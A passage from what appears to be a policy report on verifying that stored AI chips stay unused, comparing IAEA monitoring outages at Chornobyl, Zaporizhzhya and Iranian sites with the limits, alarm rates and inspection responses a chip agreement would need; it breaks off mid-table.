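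The IAEA's digital cameras store pictures locally as well as sending them out, so a broken data link causes only a transmission gap as long as the cameras keep running and their memory has room. At one picture every ten seconds, the old 150,000-picture card would give inspectors 17 days to restore the link or collect the card.

Inspectors can also use remote monitoring to learn when the equipment itself needs attention. In 2011, IAEA headquarters collected data on the condition of its remote systems every night. That is frequent enough for nuclear material, but a camera failure just after one check could go unnoticed for nearly 24 hours. A chip store would need checks at least every hour, with an immediate alarm if a scheduled message failed to arrive.

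### Published failure rates

Inspectors need equipment that works for as long as they are away. Richter gives three months as an example, and the IAEA tests its unattended monitoring systems for at least 90 days before installing them. In 1977 the agency explained that if an instrument failed and had no duplicate, inspectors could recover the missing information only by taking a new inventory, which was expensive and slow. Chip inspectors could not recover it even with a new inventory.

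Reliability has improved since then, although the published figures measure different things. Gartner, Heaysman and colleagues (1987), in *Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards*, put the reliability of the IAEA's film cameras at 95.7 percent in 1986, counting human errors as failures. Gartner and Dawes put the video system's reliability at over 98 percent over 26,000 pictures, which is 90 days at five-minute intervals. If a store had ten such systems, each with exactly a 98 percent chance of lasting the quarter, the chance that at least one failed would be about 18 percent.

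Shorter image intervals may also wear equipment out. Hooper and Kerr (1984), in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, found the number of pictures before a failure a more useful measure than the elapsed time. Film cameras had to advance the film for every picture. Digital cameras have far fewer moving parts, so this wear should matter less now.

Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment* that the first digital cameras failed only once in 170 camera-months of field tests, or about 14 years of operation. After the IAEA approved the cameras in 1998, some lost their settings or put the wrong dates on pictures. The manufacturer released new firmware in December 1999, but the same failures returned within months. In August 2000 a laboratory reproduced them by exposing a camera to neutrons.

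The IAEA had installed cameras in places with high neutron levels, although its specifications had not mentioned radiation. Identifying and correcting the problem cost the US support programme more than $500,000, not counting independent tests. Inspectors of a chip store should also test their equipment in the conditions where it will run, even without a reactor nearby. Clock errors should particularly concern them, because a picture with the wrong date could make a long gap look short.

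The IAEA says its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors exceeded 99.9 percent "availability" in the year to June 2025, the latest official figure. The agency defines availability as one minus the ratio of failures to system uses, so a failure lasting five minutes counts the same as one lasting two months. The figure therefore doesn't show that each device was out for less than nine hours a year, as it would if it measured the share of time the equipment was working.

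The report does not define a "use" either. If a use is one camera running for three months, a store with 20 cameras would have 80 uses a year and could expect a failure less than once every 12 years. If a use is one camera running for one day, failures could come as often as every seven weeks. The figure may also leave out losses from outside causes, such as those at Ukrainian nuclear sites during the war. The IAEA does not appear to publish how many hours its current cameras are out of service, the figure a chip inspectorate would most need.

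Monitoring equipment also ages. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (2016), Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi expected the cameras that the IAEA introduced in 2010 to start becoming obsolete in 2025. In a study of storing spent fuel for 50 years or more, Argonne National Laboratory recommends planning to replace monitoring equipment periodically. At a chip storage site, the new cameras should be running before anyone switches off the old ones.

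### Two systems and one power supply

Suppose a store has two monitoring systems, either of which could show that no racks had left, and each is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their faults are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Those 53 minutes are an average and would rarely come as one short outage each year. If repairs take 12 hours on average and outage lengths vary randomly, the two systems would be down together about once every seven years, for about six hours. If repairs take ten days, they would be down together only about once every 137 years, but for about five days, which is long enough for a round trip by the middle estimate. Fast repairs therefore matter even when total downtime stays the same.

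A shared power supply removes much of this benefit. The next table keeps each system's downtime at 1 percent but varies how much of it comes from power failures that stop both systems.

| Share of downtime from the common supply | Both systems down per year |
|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| 10 percent | 9.5 hours |
| 50 percent | 44 hours |
| All | 88 hours |

Even if only a tenth of the downtime comes from the shared power supply, both systems are down together for more than ten times as long as they would be if they failed independently. If all of it does, the second system doesn't reduce the time without monitoring. Separate batteries help if they outlast the power cut.

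Two cameras may also share other faults. The US laboratory PNNL notes that a second camera fully backs up the first if the first fails or if something blocks or jars it. But if both are the same model, one design fault could stop both, as vulnerability to neutron radiation could have done with the early digital cameras. When the IAEA pairs devices on hard-to-reach nuclear material, it therefore chooses two with no common way to fail or be tampered with. A chip store could pair mains-powered cameras with battery-powered electronic seals and send their data over separate links.

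A backup can also conceal a fault. The 1990 video system had two recorders that took alternate pictures, so if one stopped, the interval between pictures rose from five minutes to ten. *Reliability Analysis of the Modular Integrated System* (Laszlo and Goldman, 1989) reports that one recorder stopped for a comparatively long period during tests. Unless inspectors learn of such a fault quickly, they may be relying on a single device without knowing it.

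The calculation also assumes that faults are accidental, but an operator who wanted a gap could try to disable both systems at once. So if two systems with separate power and data links fail together, inspectors should investigate why as well as repair the equipment.

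## Monitoring outages at nuclear sites in Ukraine and Iran

The IAEA has described several monitoring outages in Ukraine and Iran because its member states asked for regular reports on both countries. These cases are the best public evidence of how inspectors judge real monitoring gaps. In Ukraine, data links failed during the war but the records survived. In Iran, inspectors lost the recordings, then the equipment, and finally access to most of the sites.

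### Two months without data from Chornobyl

The Chornobyl site has three shut-down reactors, the reactor that exploded in 1986, and two spent fuel facilities. Cameras and other unattended devices there normally send data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna in real time. The IAEA said in April 2022 that these transmissions allow it to inspect Ukrainian sites less often. When they stop, the IAEA loses part of its justification for the less frequent inspections.

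Russian forces seized the Chornobyl site on 24 February 2022, and the IAEA stopped receiving remote monitoring data from it on 27 February. The IAEA announced the loss in early March (Interfax-Ukraine, *IAEA no longer receives remote data from monitoring systems at Chornobyl NPP*). On 9 March the site also lost all outside power. According to the IAEA's *Update 17* (2022), diesel generators with two days' fuel were running the main safety systems, but the operator could not keep the normal lighting on. Outside power was stable again from 14 March.

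Russian forces left on 31 March. IAEA inspectors arrived on 26 April, 58 days after the data stopped, and verified the nuclear material over two days. The IAEA concluded that this had re-established continuity of knowledge. Technicians on the same trip upgraded the monitoring equipment and installed satellite links. Nuclear Engineering International reported that full transmission had returned by 11 May, after 73 days, though in early July the IAEA was again missing part of the data.

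The devices evidently kept recording for at least some of that time. In September 2022 the IAEA reported to its board that it had eventually recovered all safeguards data from Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya (*Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine*). By that account, the Chornobyl outage was a gap in transmission.

However, "all data" could mean only what the devices recorded, and the IAEA has not said publicly whether every device ran throughout. The agency's 2011 camera server had a 48-hour battery, which would have run out during the five days without outside power unless the generators also supplied the server. A camera in an unlit hall may also have recorded only darkness. The two months may therefore include an observation gap of a few days.

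The monitoring gap hardly mattered at Chornobyl because inspectors could check the fuel in person. The IAEA based its April conclusion on that check and did not mention any recordings. Inspectors at a chip store could not rely on a count instead, and they would most want to see the record from the five days without power.

### Zaporizhzhya's lost links and late inventory

Zaporizhzhya, with six reactors, is Ukraine's largest nuclear power plant. Russian forces took control of it on 4 March 2022, but its Ukrainian staff kept running it. Its data link was down by 10 March. The IAEA later described interruptions of several days at an unnamed Ukrainian facility, which may have been Zaporizhzhya. The agency recovered all the data from those periods and considered continuity of knowledge re-established. It did not mention a special visit.

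The link failed again on 30 May. The IAEA says it was restored on 12 June, after 13 days. Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that operates the plant, said it was restored on 10 June, according to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022). Energoatom added that the data had stayed on protected servers at the plant and that the IAEA had confirmed receiving them.

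A two-day disagreement about when a gap ended matters little for reactor fuel, but for stored chips, two days is longer than the fast estimate of 34 hours for a 10^24 FLOP round trip. A chip agreement would therefore have to define when a gap ends, most safely by the timestamps on the recovered recordings, after inspectors had checked the clocks.

After 13 days without data, the link was restored and the IAEA began downloading the camera images so that inspectors could confirm that continuity of knowledge had not been lost. The gap alone did not establish whether it had been. The connection failed again on 25 June and returned on 1 July.

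The IAEA does not appear to have published a separate result for the image review. In its September report, the agency covered the outages together, stating that all the data had been recovered and that nothing it had evaluated gave rise to a proliferation concern. Inspectors therefore probably found nothing alarming in the images. A chip inspectorate would need a stronger finding, closer to confirmation that the cameras had a clear view of the fuel on all 13 days.

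The IAEA was more worried about physical inventories, which cameras could not take. Inspectors must take one at each reactor within 12 to 14 months of the last. The operator had refuelled two of the Zaporizhzhya reactors and left them open so that inspectors could verify the fuel. In June the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that safeguards in Ukraine would be compromised if he could not send inspectors.

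Inspectors took the two inventories in early September, after the deadline had passed. The IAEA said it would consider the delay in its yearly conclusions about Ukraine. Even though the agency had a time limit in months, exceeding it led to a further assessment rather than an automatic finding that knowledge was lost.

In the meantime, the IAEA used satellite images to follow events at the plant. It obtained them daily before its mission at the end of August, and the mission team then checked the agency's interpretation of the images on the ground. The images helped show damage and whether the plant was operating, but they could not replace an inventory of the fuel inside.

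### Iran's withheld recordings and missing cameras

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than ordinary safeguards require. The extra monitoring covered the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped meeting its commitments in February 2021. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and did not let the IAEA see them.

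In June 2022 Iran had all the surveillance and monitoring equipment installed under the agreement removed. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had consequently lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, some centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be possible to restore that knowledge.

For the first 16 months, cameras were recording but inspectors could not view the recordings. The Zaporizhzhya recordings were also on the operator's premises, but the operator handed them over. A recording that the host country controls can close a gap only if the host releases it and inspectors can verify that it is unaltered. Until then, inspectors have to treat the period as an observation gap. A chip store should send copies abroad as often as possible and keep the local copy in a sealed device that the host cannot open unnoticed.

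The centrifuge case is closer to the chip problem than either Ukrainian case. At Chornobyl, inspectors had an earlier inventory of the fuel and could compare it with what they found. A centrifuge workshop, however, produces new machines. If Iran presented 1,000 centrifuges, inspectors could count them but still not know how many others the workshops had made. That is probably why the agency regards the loss as permanent, though the report does not state the reason.

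By the time inspectors return, a training run may also be over and the model may be somewhere else, so they could lose their knowledge of what the stored chips had done just as permanently.

### Iranian uranium after the June 2025 strikes

Inspectors continued to check Iran's declared uranium until June 2025. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the IAEA stopped its verification work. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety.

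The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which it had verified all but 8 kg. The total is about ten significant quantities. The material was uranium hexafluoride, one of the compounds with a conversion time of one to three weeks.

On 30 July, 47 days after verification stopped, the agency wrote to Iran that a check was overdue because the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The agency did not say that continuity of knowledge had ended at the one-month mark.

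Inspectors regained some access in late August. Iran counted 11 inspections by 11 November, all at sites the strikes had not damaged. Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. In its report of 12 November, the IAEA stated that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium previously declared at those sites. It did not give a date for the loss, and it described verification of the uranium as long overdue after five months without access.

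On 20 November Iran ended the agreement under which inspectors had begun to return. In early February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the site had come under illegal military attack and repeated that normal safeguards were impracticable. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped the inspections again.

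The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that the agency had received no access to Iran's declared sites and no information on their state, apart from an inspection of the Bushehr power plant at the start of that month. The agency could not determine the amount, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, and it called for urgent action on the lost continuity of knowledge. In September, the EU noted that inspectors had carried out no inspections in the latest reporting period.

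Little had changed by November. The agency's next report was confidential, but journalists saw it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes Iran's position that inspection talks could not go ahead while the United States was threatening further attacks. The IAEA replied that it could resume work at short notice.

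Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board on 19 November that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. They were evidently counting from June 2025, when verification stopped, rather than from the November 2025 report. This is sensible because what happened in the first five months is as unknown as what happened later.

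### No published number of days

The table sets out the main cases. The lengths come from the dates above, and the Iranian ones run to November 2026.

| Case | Length | Surviving record | IAEA's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl, from 27 February 2022 | 58 days until inspection, 73 until full transmission | All data recovered, according to the IAEA | Continuity re-established by checking the material |
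| Unnamed Ukrainian facility, early 2022 | Several days each time | All data recovered | Continuity re-established |
| Zaporizhzhya, from 30 May 2022 | 13 days | Images and other data kept at the plant | Images sent for review; no separate result published |
| Zaporizhzhya, from 25 June 2022 | 6 days | All data recovered | No separate result published |
| Iranian centrifuge production, from February 2021 | More than 5 years | Iran withheld recordings, then removed the equipment | Continuity lost and impossible to restore |
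| Uranium at bombed Iranian sites, from 13 June 2025 | 17 months | None available to inspectors | Continuity lost; new reports and checks needed |

The IAEA did not announce in any of these cases that knowledge would expire after a set number of days, though it may have unpublished internal guidance. Its public judgements follow the surviving records and the inspectors' access much more closely than the length of the outage. It could restore continuity at Chornobyl after 58 days by verifying the fuel, but could only write a letter after 47 days in Iran.

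The type of material may also have mattered. The IAEA's usual goal for spent fuel is three months, and inspectors reached Chornobyl within that time. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, which had already passed when the agency wrote to Iran. A footnote in the IAEA's November 2025 report explains that the risk of being unable to give assurance about the uranium grows the longer the agency cannot verify it. By this account, confidence declines gradually, and the one-month goal is a target for inspectors' work.

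The agency's wording is somewhat inconsistent. When it recovered several days of data from the unnamed Ukrainian facility, it said that continuity had been re-established, which implies that continuity had lapsed. At Zaporizhzhya, it set out to confirm that continuity had not been lost. The difference matters little in practice at a reactor, but under a chip agreement it could determine whether an outage triggers a full recount or a formal complaint. The parties should therefore decide beforehand how to classify chips while inspectors wait for the recordings.

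The effect of the records is hard to separate from the effect of cooperation. Every case with a full record comes from Ukraine, which wanted inspectors to come, kept sending them reports and helped repair the links. Both cases of lasting loss come from Iran, which restricted inspectors' access. With so few cases, nobody can say how the IAEA would treat a hostile country whose sealed cameras had kept a perfect record. A chip agreement should plan for that situation, since a government that had used its stored racks would be unlikely to help inspectors reconstruct the gap.

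### The same outages at a chip store

Nuclear material usually takes longer to exploit than stored chips. Most of these outages would have been long enough for a prohibited training run if they had happened at a chip store and left no record. The next table compares the length of each outage with the middle estimate of 4.7 days for a 10^24 FLOP round trip.

| Length of outage | Nuclear case | Complete round trips that would fit |
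|---|---|---|
| 6 days | Zaporizhzhya, June–July 2022 | 1 |
| 13 days | Zaporizhzhya, May–June 2022 | 2 |
| 58 days | Chornobyl, until inspection | 12 |
| 152 days | Iran, June–November 2025 | 32 |

A complete recording of the 13 days could rule out both round trips, so the Ukrainian cases support treating transmission gaps more leniently than observation gaps. They also show how many pictures the cameras at a chip storage site may have to store. At one picture every ten seconds, a camera would take about 500,000 in 58 days, too many for the IAEA's 2011 memory card but not for a modern one.

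The recording would still arrive too late to stop anything. If someone had taken racks on the first day of the 13-day outage, the racks would, by the middle estimate, have been back in place more than a week before inspectors could download the pictures. Inspectors who promise only to detect hidden use could wait for the link to return, but those who promise timely warning have to treat the outage as a possible removal and set off for the store while the link is still down.

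In Ukraine, inspectors often could not travel. They did not reach Zaporizhzhya until about three months after the May outage began, and at Chornobyl they had to wait for the Russian withdrawal. A chip agreement that relies on a visit within 12 or 24 hours would face the same difficulty in a war. Inspectors living at the storage site would help only while it was safe to stay, and the IAEA withdrew its staff from Iran within weeks of the first strikes.

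Satellite images can fill some of the gap, but at the Isfahan tunnels the IAEA could see vehicles coming and going without being able to tell what they carried. Five lorries could hold the 62 racks in the earlier example, and they would be easy to miss among ordinary deliveries. If a store normally had no traffic, a few lorries would at least be a reason to demand an inspection, so the owners should choose a site with no other business on it.

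Bombing also creates uncertainty, which cameras cannot resolve, about what was buried or destroyed and what was removed. Some of Iran's uranium may be under rubble and some may have been moved before or after the strikes, but inspectors cannot tell how much without access. Similarly, a government whose chip store was bombed could report 200 racks destroyed when it had removed 60 of them before the attack. The draft agreement already counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. After an attack, inspectors would have to apply that rule to the wreckage and look for the remains of individual chips, because a government could easily hide the missing racks if inspectors estimated losses from the size of the damaged hall.

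War also makes these outages a poor guide to how long ordinary faults last. A mobile phone company helped restore the link at Zaporizhzhya, a repair that might have taken hours if technicians could have reached the plant freely. In a more ordinary case, the IAEA worked remotely with the operator of the South Ukraine plant to restore its data after a brief interruption over a weekend. Under the fast estimate, a chip round trip could be completed in a weekend, so a chip inspectorate could not leave such a fault until Monday unless it knew the cameras were still recording.

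## Choosing a limit when most outages are accidents

Most gaps at a chip storage site would come from ordinary faults such as blown fuses and failed network switches. A short limit gives a cheater less time, but it also forces inspectors to respond to more of these faults.

### The price of a short limit

The illustrative model below uses round numbers, not measurements. An agreement covers 100 stores, and monitoring fails twice a year at each. Repair times average four hours and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a fault is still unrepaired falls by the same proportion with every extra hour. The expected number of outages longer than L hours is then 200 × e^(−L/4) a year.

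| Limit | Outages over the limit per year | With a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 156 | 125 |
| 8 hours | 27 | 12 |
| 15 hours | 5 | 7 |
| 24 hours | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 34 hours | 0.04 | 4.5 |

The 15-hour and 34-hour rows match the fast estimates of a round trip for post-training and for new training.

Real repair times probably have a longer tail than the exponential distribution allows. A technician might reset a recorder in an hour but wait days for a replacement part. In the right-hand column, 19 outages in 20 average two hours and the rest average 42, which keeps the overall average at four hours. The short limits produce fewer alarms than under the exponential distribution, but a 24-hour limit produces more than five a year instead of one every two years. Raising the limit from 8 to 24 hours removes only about half the alarms. Keeping spare parts at every store would probably reduce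 alarms more.

American power plants provide a large record of ordinary monitoring faults, because most plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2021) found that valid data were missing for 0.6 percent of operating hours between 2015 and 2019. That is about 53 hours per instrument in a year of continuous operation, compared with eight hours in the model. The missing hours include routine maintenance and failed quality tests, so cameras might do better. If chip stores lost data at the same rate and repairs still averaged four hours, an eight-hour limit would produce about 180 alarms a year.

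About 42 percent of the missing hours fell into the category that EPA treats most harshly, which mainly covers long or frequent outages. This is consistent with some gaps being much longer than most, although EPA's summary doesn't give the lengths of individual gaps.

If one country tried to cheat in a ten-year period, an eight-hour limit would produce about 270 false alarms in the model and one real alarm. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence of cheating, and inspectors would need a response they could repeat every couple of weeks without causing a diplomatic incident.

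Regional power cuts make the workload uneven. With an eight-hour limit, if 20 of the stores share a grid and lose their monitoring for ten hours, inspectors face 20 alarms in one night, compared with the 27 they would normally expect in a year. They could visit a random sample of the stores, but a cheater could combine racks from several of them. The power cut makes it harder to run chips in place, because 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 7 megawatts. Inspectors could check the fuel levels of any large generators nearby.

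### Adding up short gaps

A limit on the length of each gap doesn't stop a country from training a model over several gaps. The country can save a copy of the partly trained model when one gap ends and continue from that copy in the next.

If the racks have to be back in the store between gaps, the country loses the fixed time and the handling time on every trip. For a gap of g hours, a fixed time of t0 and a handling time of h per rack, N racks can train for g − t0 − hN hours each. The total is greatest when N = (g − t0)/(2h), which gives

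useful rack-hours = (g − t0)²/(4h)

A rack-hour is one rack training for one hour. A GB200 rack needs about 390 hours to reach 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit. If each rack starts work on arrival, as in the fast round-trip estimate, the total number of rack-hours doubles. The next table uses that estimate, with a fixed time of six hours plus six minutes of handling per rack.

| Length of each gap | Useful rack-hours per gap | Gaps needed for 10^23 FLOP | Total outage that could allow 10^23 FLOP |
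|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours or less | 0 | Impossible | No cap needed |
| 8 hours | 20 | 20 | 156 hours |
| 10 hours | 80 | 5 | 49 hours |
| 12 hours | 180 | 3 | 26 hours |
| 14 hours | 320 | 2 | 17 hours |

The last column gives a cap on total outage time for each limit on single gaps. Inspectors could tolerate up to 156 hours of outages in total with an eight-hour limit, but only 26 hours with a 12-hour limit, because the cheater loses a smaller share of each longer gap to driving and handling. Under the middle estimate, the fixed time alone is a day, so gaps of up to 24 hours would be useless to the cheater however many there were.

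These figures assume that the cheater knows when each gap will end. That is realistic for a gap the cheater has arranged, but not for an accident. Someone who takes racks out during a real power cut risks the cameras coming back on before the racks are returned.

Chips that can run in place lose no time to handling, so every outage adds to the total. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours. The cap on total outage time is therefore

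70,000 ÷ number of H100-equivalents in the store

which gives 70 hours for 1,000 H100-equivalents, 7 hours for 10,000 and 42 minutes for 100,000. The ordinary faults in the model last eight hours a year per store. A store of 10,000 could therefore use up its whole allowance within a year without anyone cheating. For new training at 10^24 FLOP, the same store's allowance would be 70 hours, which would last nearly nine years in the model but only 16 months at the EPA rate.

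Inspectors wouldn't have to count a camera outage towards this cap if an independent power meter showed that the chips had stayed off.

Where some chips stay on for permitted work, tests that check power readings for signs of training also produce false alarms. One version of Kimpson and colleagues' method gave two false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without training. At that rate, running it every day at 100 sites would produce about 37 false alarms a year. If inspectors ran it only for the 200 camera outages each year, using a day of readings each time, they could expect one false alarm every five years.

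Deciding how far back to count outages is difficult because a country could save a partly trained model and resume training at any later time. Under a cap on any 12-month period, a patient country could use most of its allowance each year and finish training in the second or third. To cover five years, the parties could divide the allowance by five, which would leave a store of 10,000 chips with 14 hours a year under the limit for new training.

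Better training methods could also make computation from earlier gaps more valuable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce a 70-hour allowance to less than ten hours.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied a related problem since the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspectorate with limited resources tries to catch an operator who may cheat and plans around the inspections. In many of these models, the operator's gain is proportional to how long a violation goes undetected.

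*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) gives the random schedule that minimises the worst expected loss when the operator can't see the inspections. Suppose there is one inspection in a 90-day period and a full stocktake at the end. If the inspection is always on day 45, the operator can start cheating just afterwards and go undetected for 45 days. Under Diamond's schedule, the inspectors draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and inspect on day 90 × (1 − e^(−u)), which is never later than day 57. The expected time to detection is then at most about 33 days, whenever the operator starts cheating.

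The advantage of hiding inspections grows with the number of inspections. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) approximates the expected time to detection as T/(2k + 2/3) for k hidden inspections in a period of length T. If the operator can see each inspection and react to it, the best possible expected time is T/(k + 1). With 12 inspections in 90 days, the expected time is 3.6 days for hidden inspections and 6.9 days for visible ones. An operator would notice a visit or a video call but might not notice when inspectors download and review camera pictures, so a hidden schedule suits that kind of remote check better.

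Routine visits cannot enforce a limit measured in hours. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model with several facilities, the expected time to detection is T × N/(N + k), where N is the number of sites and k is the number of error-free visits in a period T. Even with 1,000 visits a year to 100 stores, this is about 33 days. Inspectors therefore have to make most of their visits to stores where monitoring has just failed.

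These models also assume that the final stocktake always exposes the violation, which is false if racks are borrowed and returned before the stocktake. A "critical time" game, in which inspectors win only if they detect the violation before a deadline, is closer to the chip problem.

For nuclear inspections, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, preferred to minimise the time to detection rather than set a critical time. They found a critical time hard to justify when the international response to a violation is so slow, and nobody had quantified the gains and penalties that the model requires. The first objection is weaker for stored chips if inspectors promise only to detect hidden use, because the return of the racks sets a real deadline. It still applies if they promise to warn others in time to act. In a small example, Avenhaus and Krieger showed that an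 inspection plan that deters cheating under a critical time also deters it when the operator cares only about the time to detection.

False alarms enter the theory in a model by Avenhaus and Canty, in which both sides can change their plans after each inspection. The operator gains d for each day of undetected cheating, pays a penalty b for cheating and loses f in a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm is α, and the probability that an inspection misses a violation is β. With one inspection in a period of T days, plus the final stocktake, the operator behaves legally if

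b/d > (T + αf/d)/(2 − β)

If T is 90 days, β is 10 percent and there are no false alarms, the penalty must outweigh 47 days of gains from cheating. If instead α is 20 percent and the operator loses as much from each false alarm as it would gain from 30 days of cheating, the penalty must outweigh 51 days. False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest operator suffers them too, which makes honesty less attractive. The effect is modest here, but it means a stricter limit doesn't always deter more.

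*Imperfect inspection games over time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) describes an earlier model that also included false alarms but made one side's loss the other's gain. Avenhaus and Krieger consider that unrealistic because a false alarm leaves both sides worse off. The same is true at a chip store, where an unnecessary recount uses up the inspectors' time and disrupts the owner's work.

The assumption of a steady daily gain is also doubtful for chips. A half-finished training run may be worth little, so almost all of the gain could come at the end.

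### Gaps just below the limit

Once the parties announce an eight-hour limit, a cheater knows that a gap of seven hours and fifty minutes will bring no response. Air pollution monitoring in the United States offers evidence that people exploit this kind of knowledge.

Some American air pollution monitors take measurements only one day in six, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days, because places temporarily reduced pollution on the monitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions.

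Other monitors seem to have stopped at convenient times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors shut down more often when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas, among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide. Most places showed no such pattern, but nobody would have found the exceptions by looking at each outage separately.

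EPA's inspector general examined the problem again in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), nearly 36 percent of the sites that measured intermittently had worse air when they were offline. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference counted, since some sites would look worse by chance. Oil & Gas Watch quotes the inspector general as cautioning that the results don't indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

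Chip inspectors could look for similar patterns in the lengths of outages. Under the exponential model, they should expect about eight outages a year that last between seven and eight hours, and six that last between eight and nine. Twenty outages of seven to eight hours would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But each store has only two outages a year, so gathering enough evidence against one operator could take years.

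A better remedy is to make every gap risky for a cheater by having inspectors check a random tenth of the gaps below the limit. This would add about 17 checks a year to the 27 responses that an eight-hour limit already requires. By the fast estimate, a cheater would need 20 eight-hour gaps to reach 10^23 FLOP. If every check found the missing racks, the chance of going undetected through all 20 would be about 12 percent. With a 12-hour limit, the cheater would need only three gaps and would have a 73 percent chance of going undetected. Random checks therefore work well only with a fairly short limit, and inspectors have to make them while the racks are away.

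### From the alarm to the open door

A gap continues while inspectors travel. If a gap must not exceed 15 hours and inspectors need 12 hours to reach the store, as in the earlier example, they have to leave within three hours of the failure. In the exponential model, about 94 outages a year last at least three hours, but only about five last 15 hours. Inspectors could turn back when the cameras recovered, but they would still start about 94 journeys a year. If they were based two hours away, they could wait 13 hours before leaving and would start about eight.

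Inspectors may also be delayed after they reach the site. Curtis, Gitau and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, studied the time between the notice of a nuclear inspection and the inspectors' entry, and warn that an operator could use it to remove or disguise undeclared material. Inspectors may have to wait for a government representative or the right staff, complete safety training, or deal with guards who weren't told to expect them. Some of these delays are legitimate, but inspectors outside the gate can't easily tell which.

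The IAEA's standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections, though it allows some without notice. A 24-hour notice period would be longer than the 15-hour round trip. A chip agreement would need to let inspectors in immediately after an outage, and to count any wait at the gate as part of the gap.

Inspectors could live at the largest stores. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. Teams of that size at 100 chip stores would require 3,000 people. Watching a storeroom should take far fewer people, but round-the-clock shifts would still be expensive at small sites.

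Curtis and colleagues also suggest monitoring equipment that the operator activates when the IAEA announces an inspection, with a time stamp to prove when it started. A chip store could avoid some of the journeys in a similar way, by keeping a sealed, battery-powered spare camera. When the main cameras failed, the operator would have, say, 30 minutes to start it. If inspectors could authenticate its pictures and they showed every rack in place, the observation gap would end at that point. Curtis and colleagues expected the cost of developing and maintaining process monitoring to discourage its use at the nuclear sites they examined, but a spare camera should be much cheaper than specialised radiation detectors.

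### One cutoff or several

With a single cutoff, inspectors do nothing until a gap reaches the limit, then declare a custody break and verify everything again. A graded system starts with a less demanding response and adds to it as the gap grows. For example, inspectors might call the operator and ask for live video after one hour, visit after eight hours and verify everything again after 24.

The next table compares the staff time these rules take in the two versions of the model, assuming a quarter of a working day for a call, six days for a visit and 60 days for a full re-verification. These three figures are invented, so only the comparison between the rows matters.

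| Rule | Staff days per year | With a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-verification after 1 hour | 9,300 | 7,500 |
| Full re-verification after 8 hours | 1,600 | 700 |
| Full re-verification after 24 hours | 30 | 340 |
| Call after 1 hour, visit after 8, full re-verification after 24 | 230 | 440 |

The graded system requires far fewer staff days than either of the short cutoffs. It requires 100 to 200 more staff days than a single 24-hour cutoff, but it gives inspectors an early look at every outage longer than an hour. A cheater who plans a 23-hour gap would face both a call and a visit.

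The IAEA already grades its own performance in a similar way. According to FDD, the agency could count a timeliness goal as partly met if it had carried out more than 70 percent of the required checks and overrun the time limits by no more than 30 percent. In 2000 it fully met the goals at 85 percent of facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material, and partly met them at another 7 percent. A missed goal was not by itself evidence of diversion. If every overrun had counted as a custody break, the agency would have had to declare breaks at about 40 facilities that year.

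US power plant emissions rules use a more detailed scale that accounts for both single gaps and total outage time. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out how plants must fill in missing readings. The table shows the rule for sulphur dioxide, where availability is the share of the past year's operating hours with valid data.

| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
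|---|---|---|
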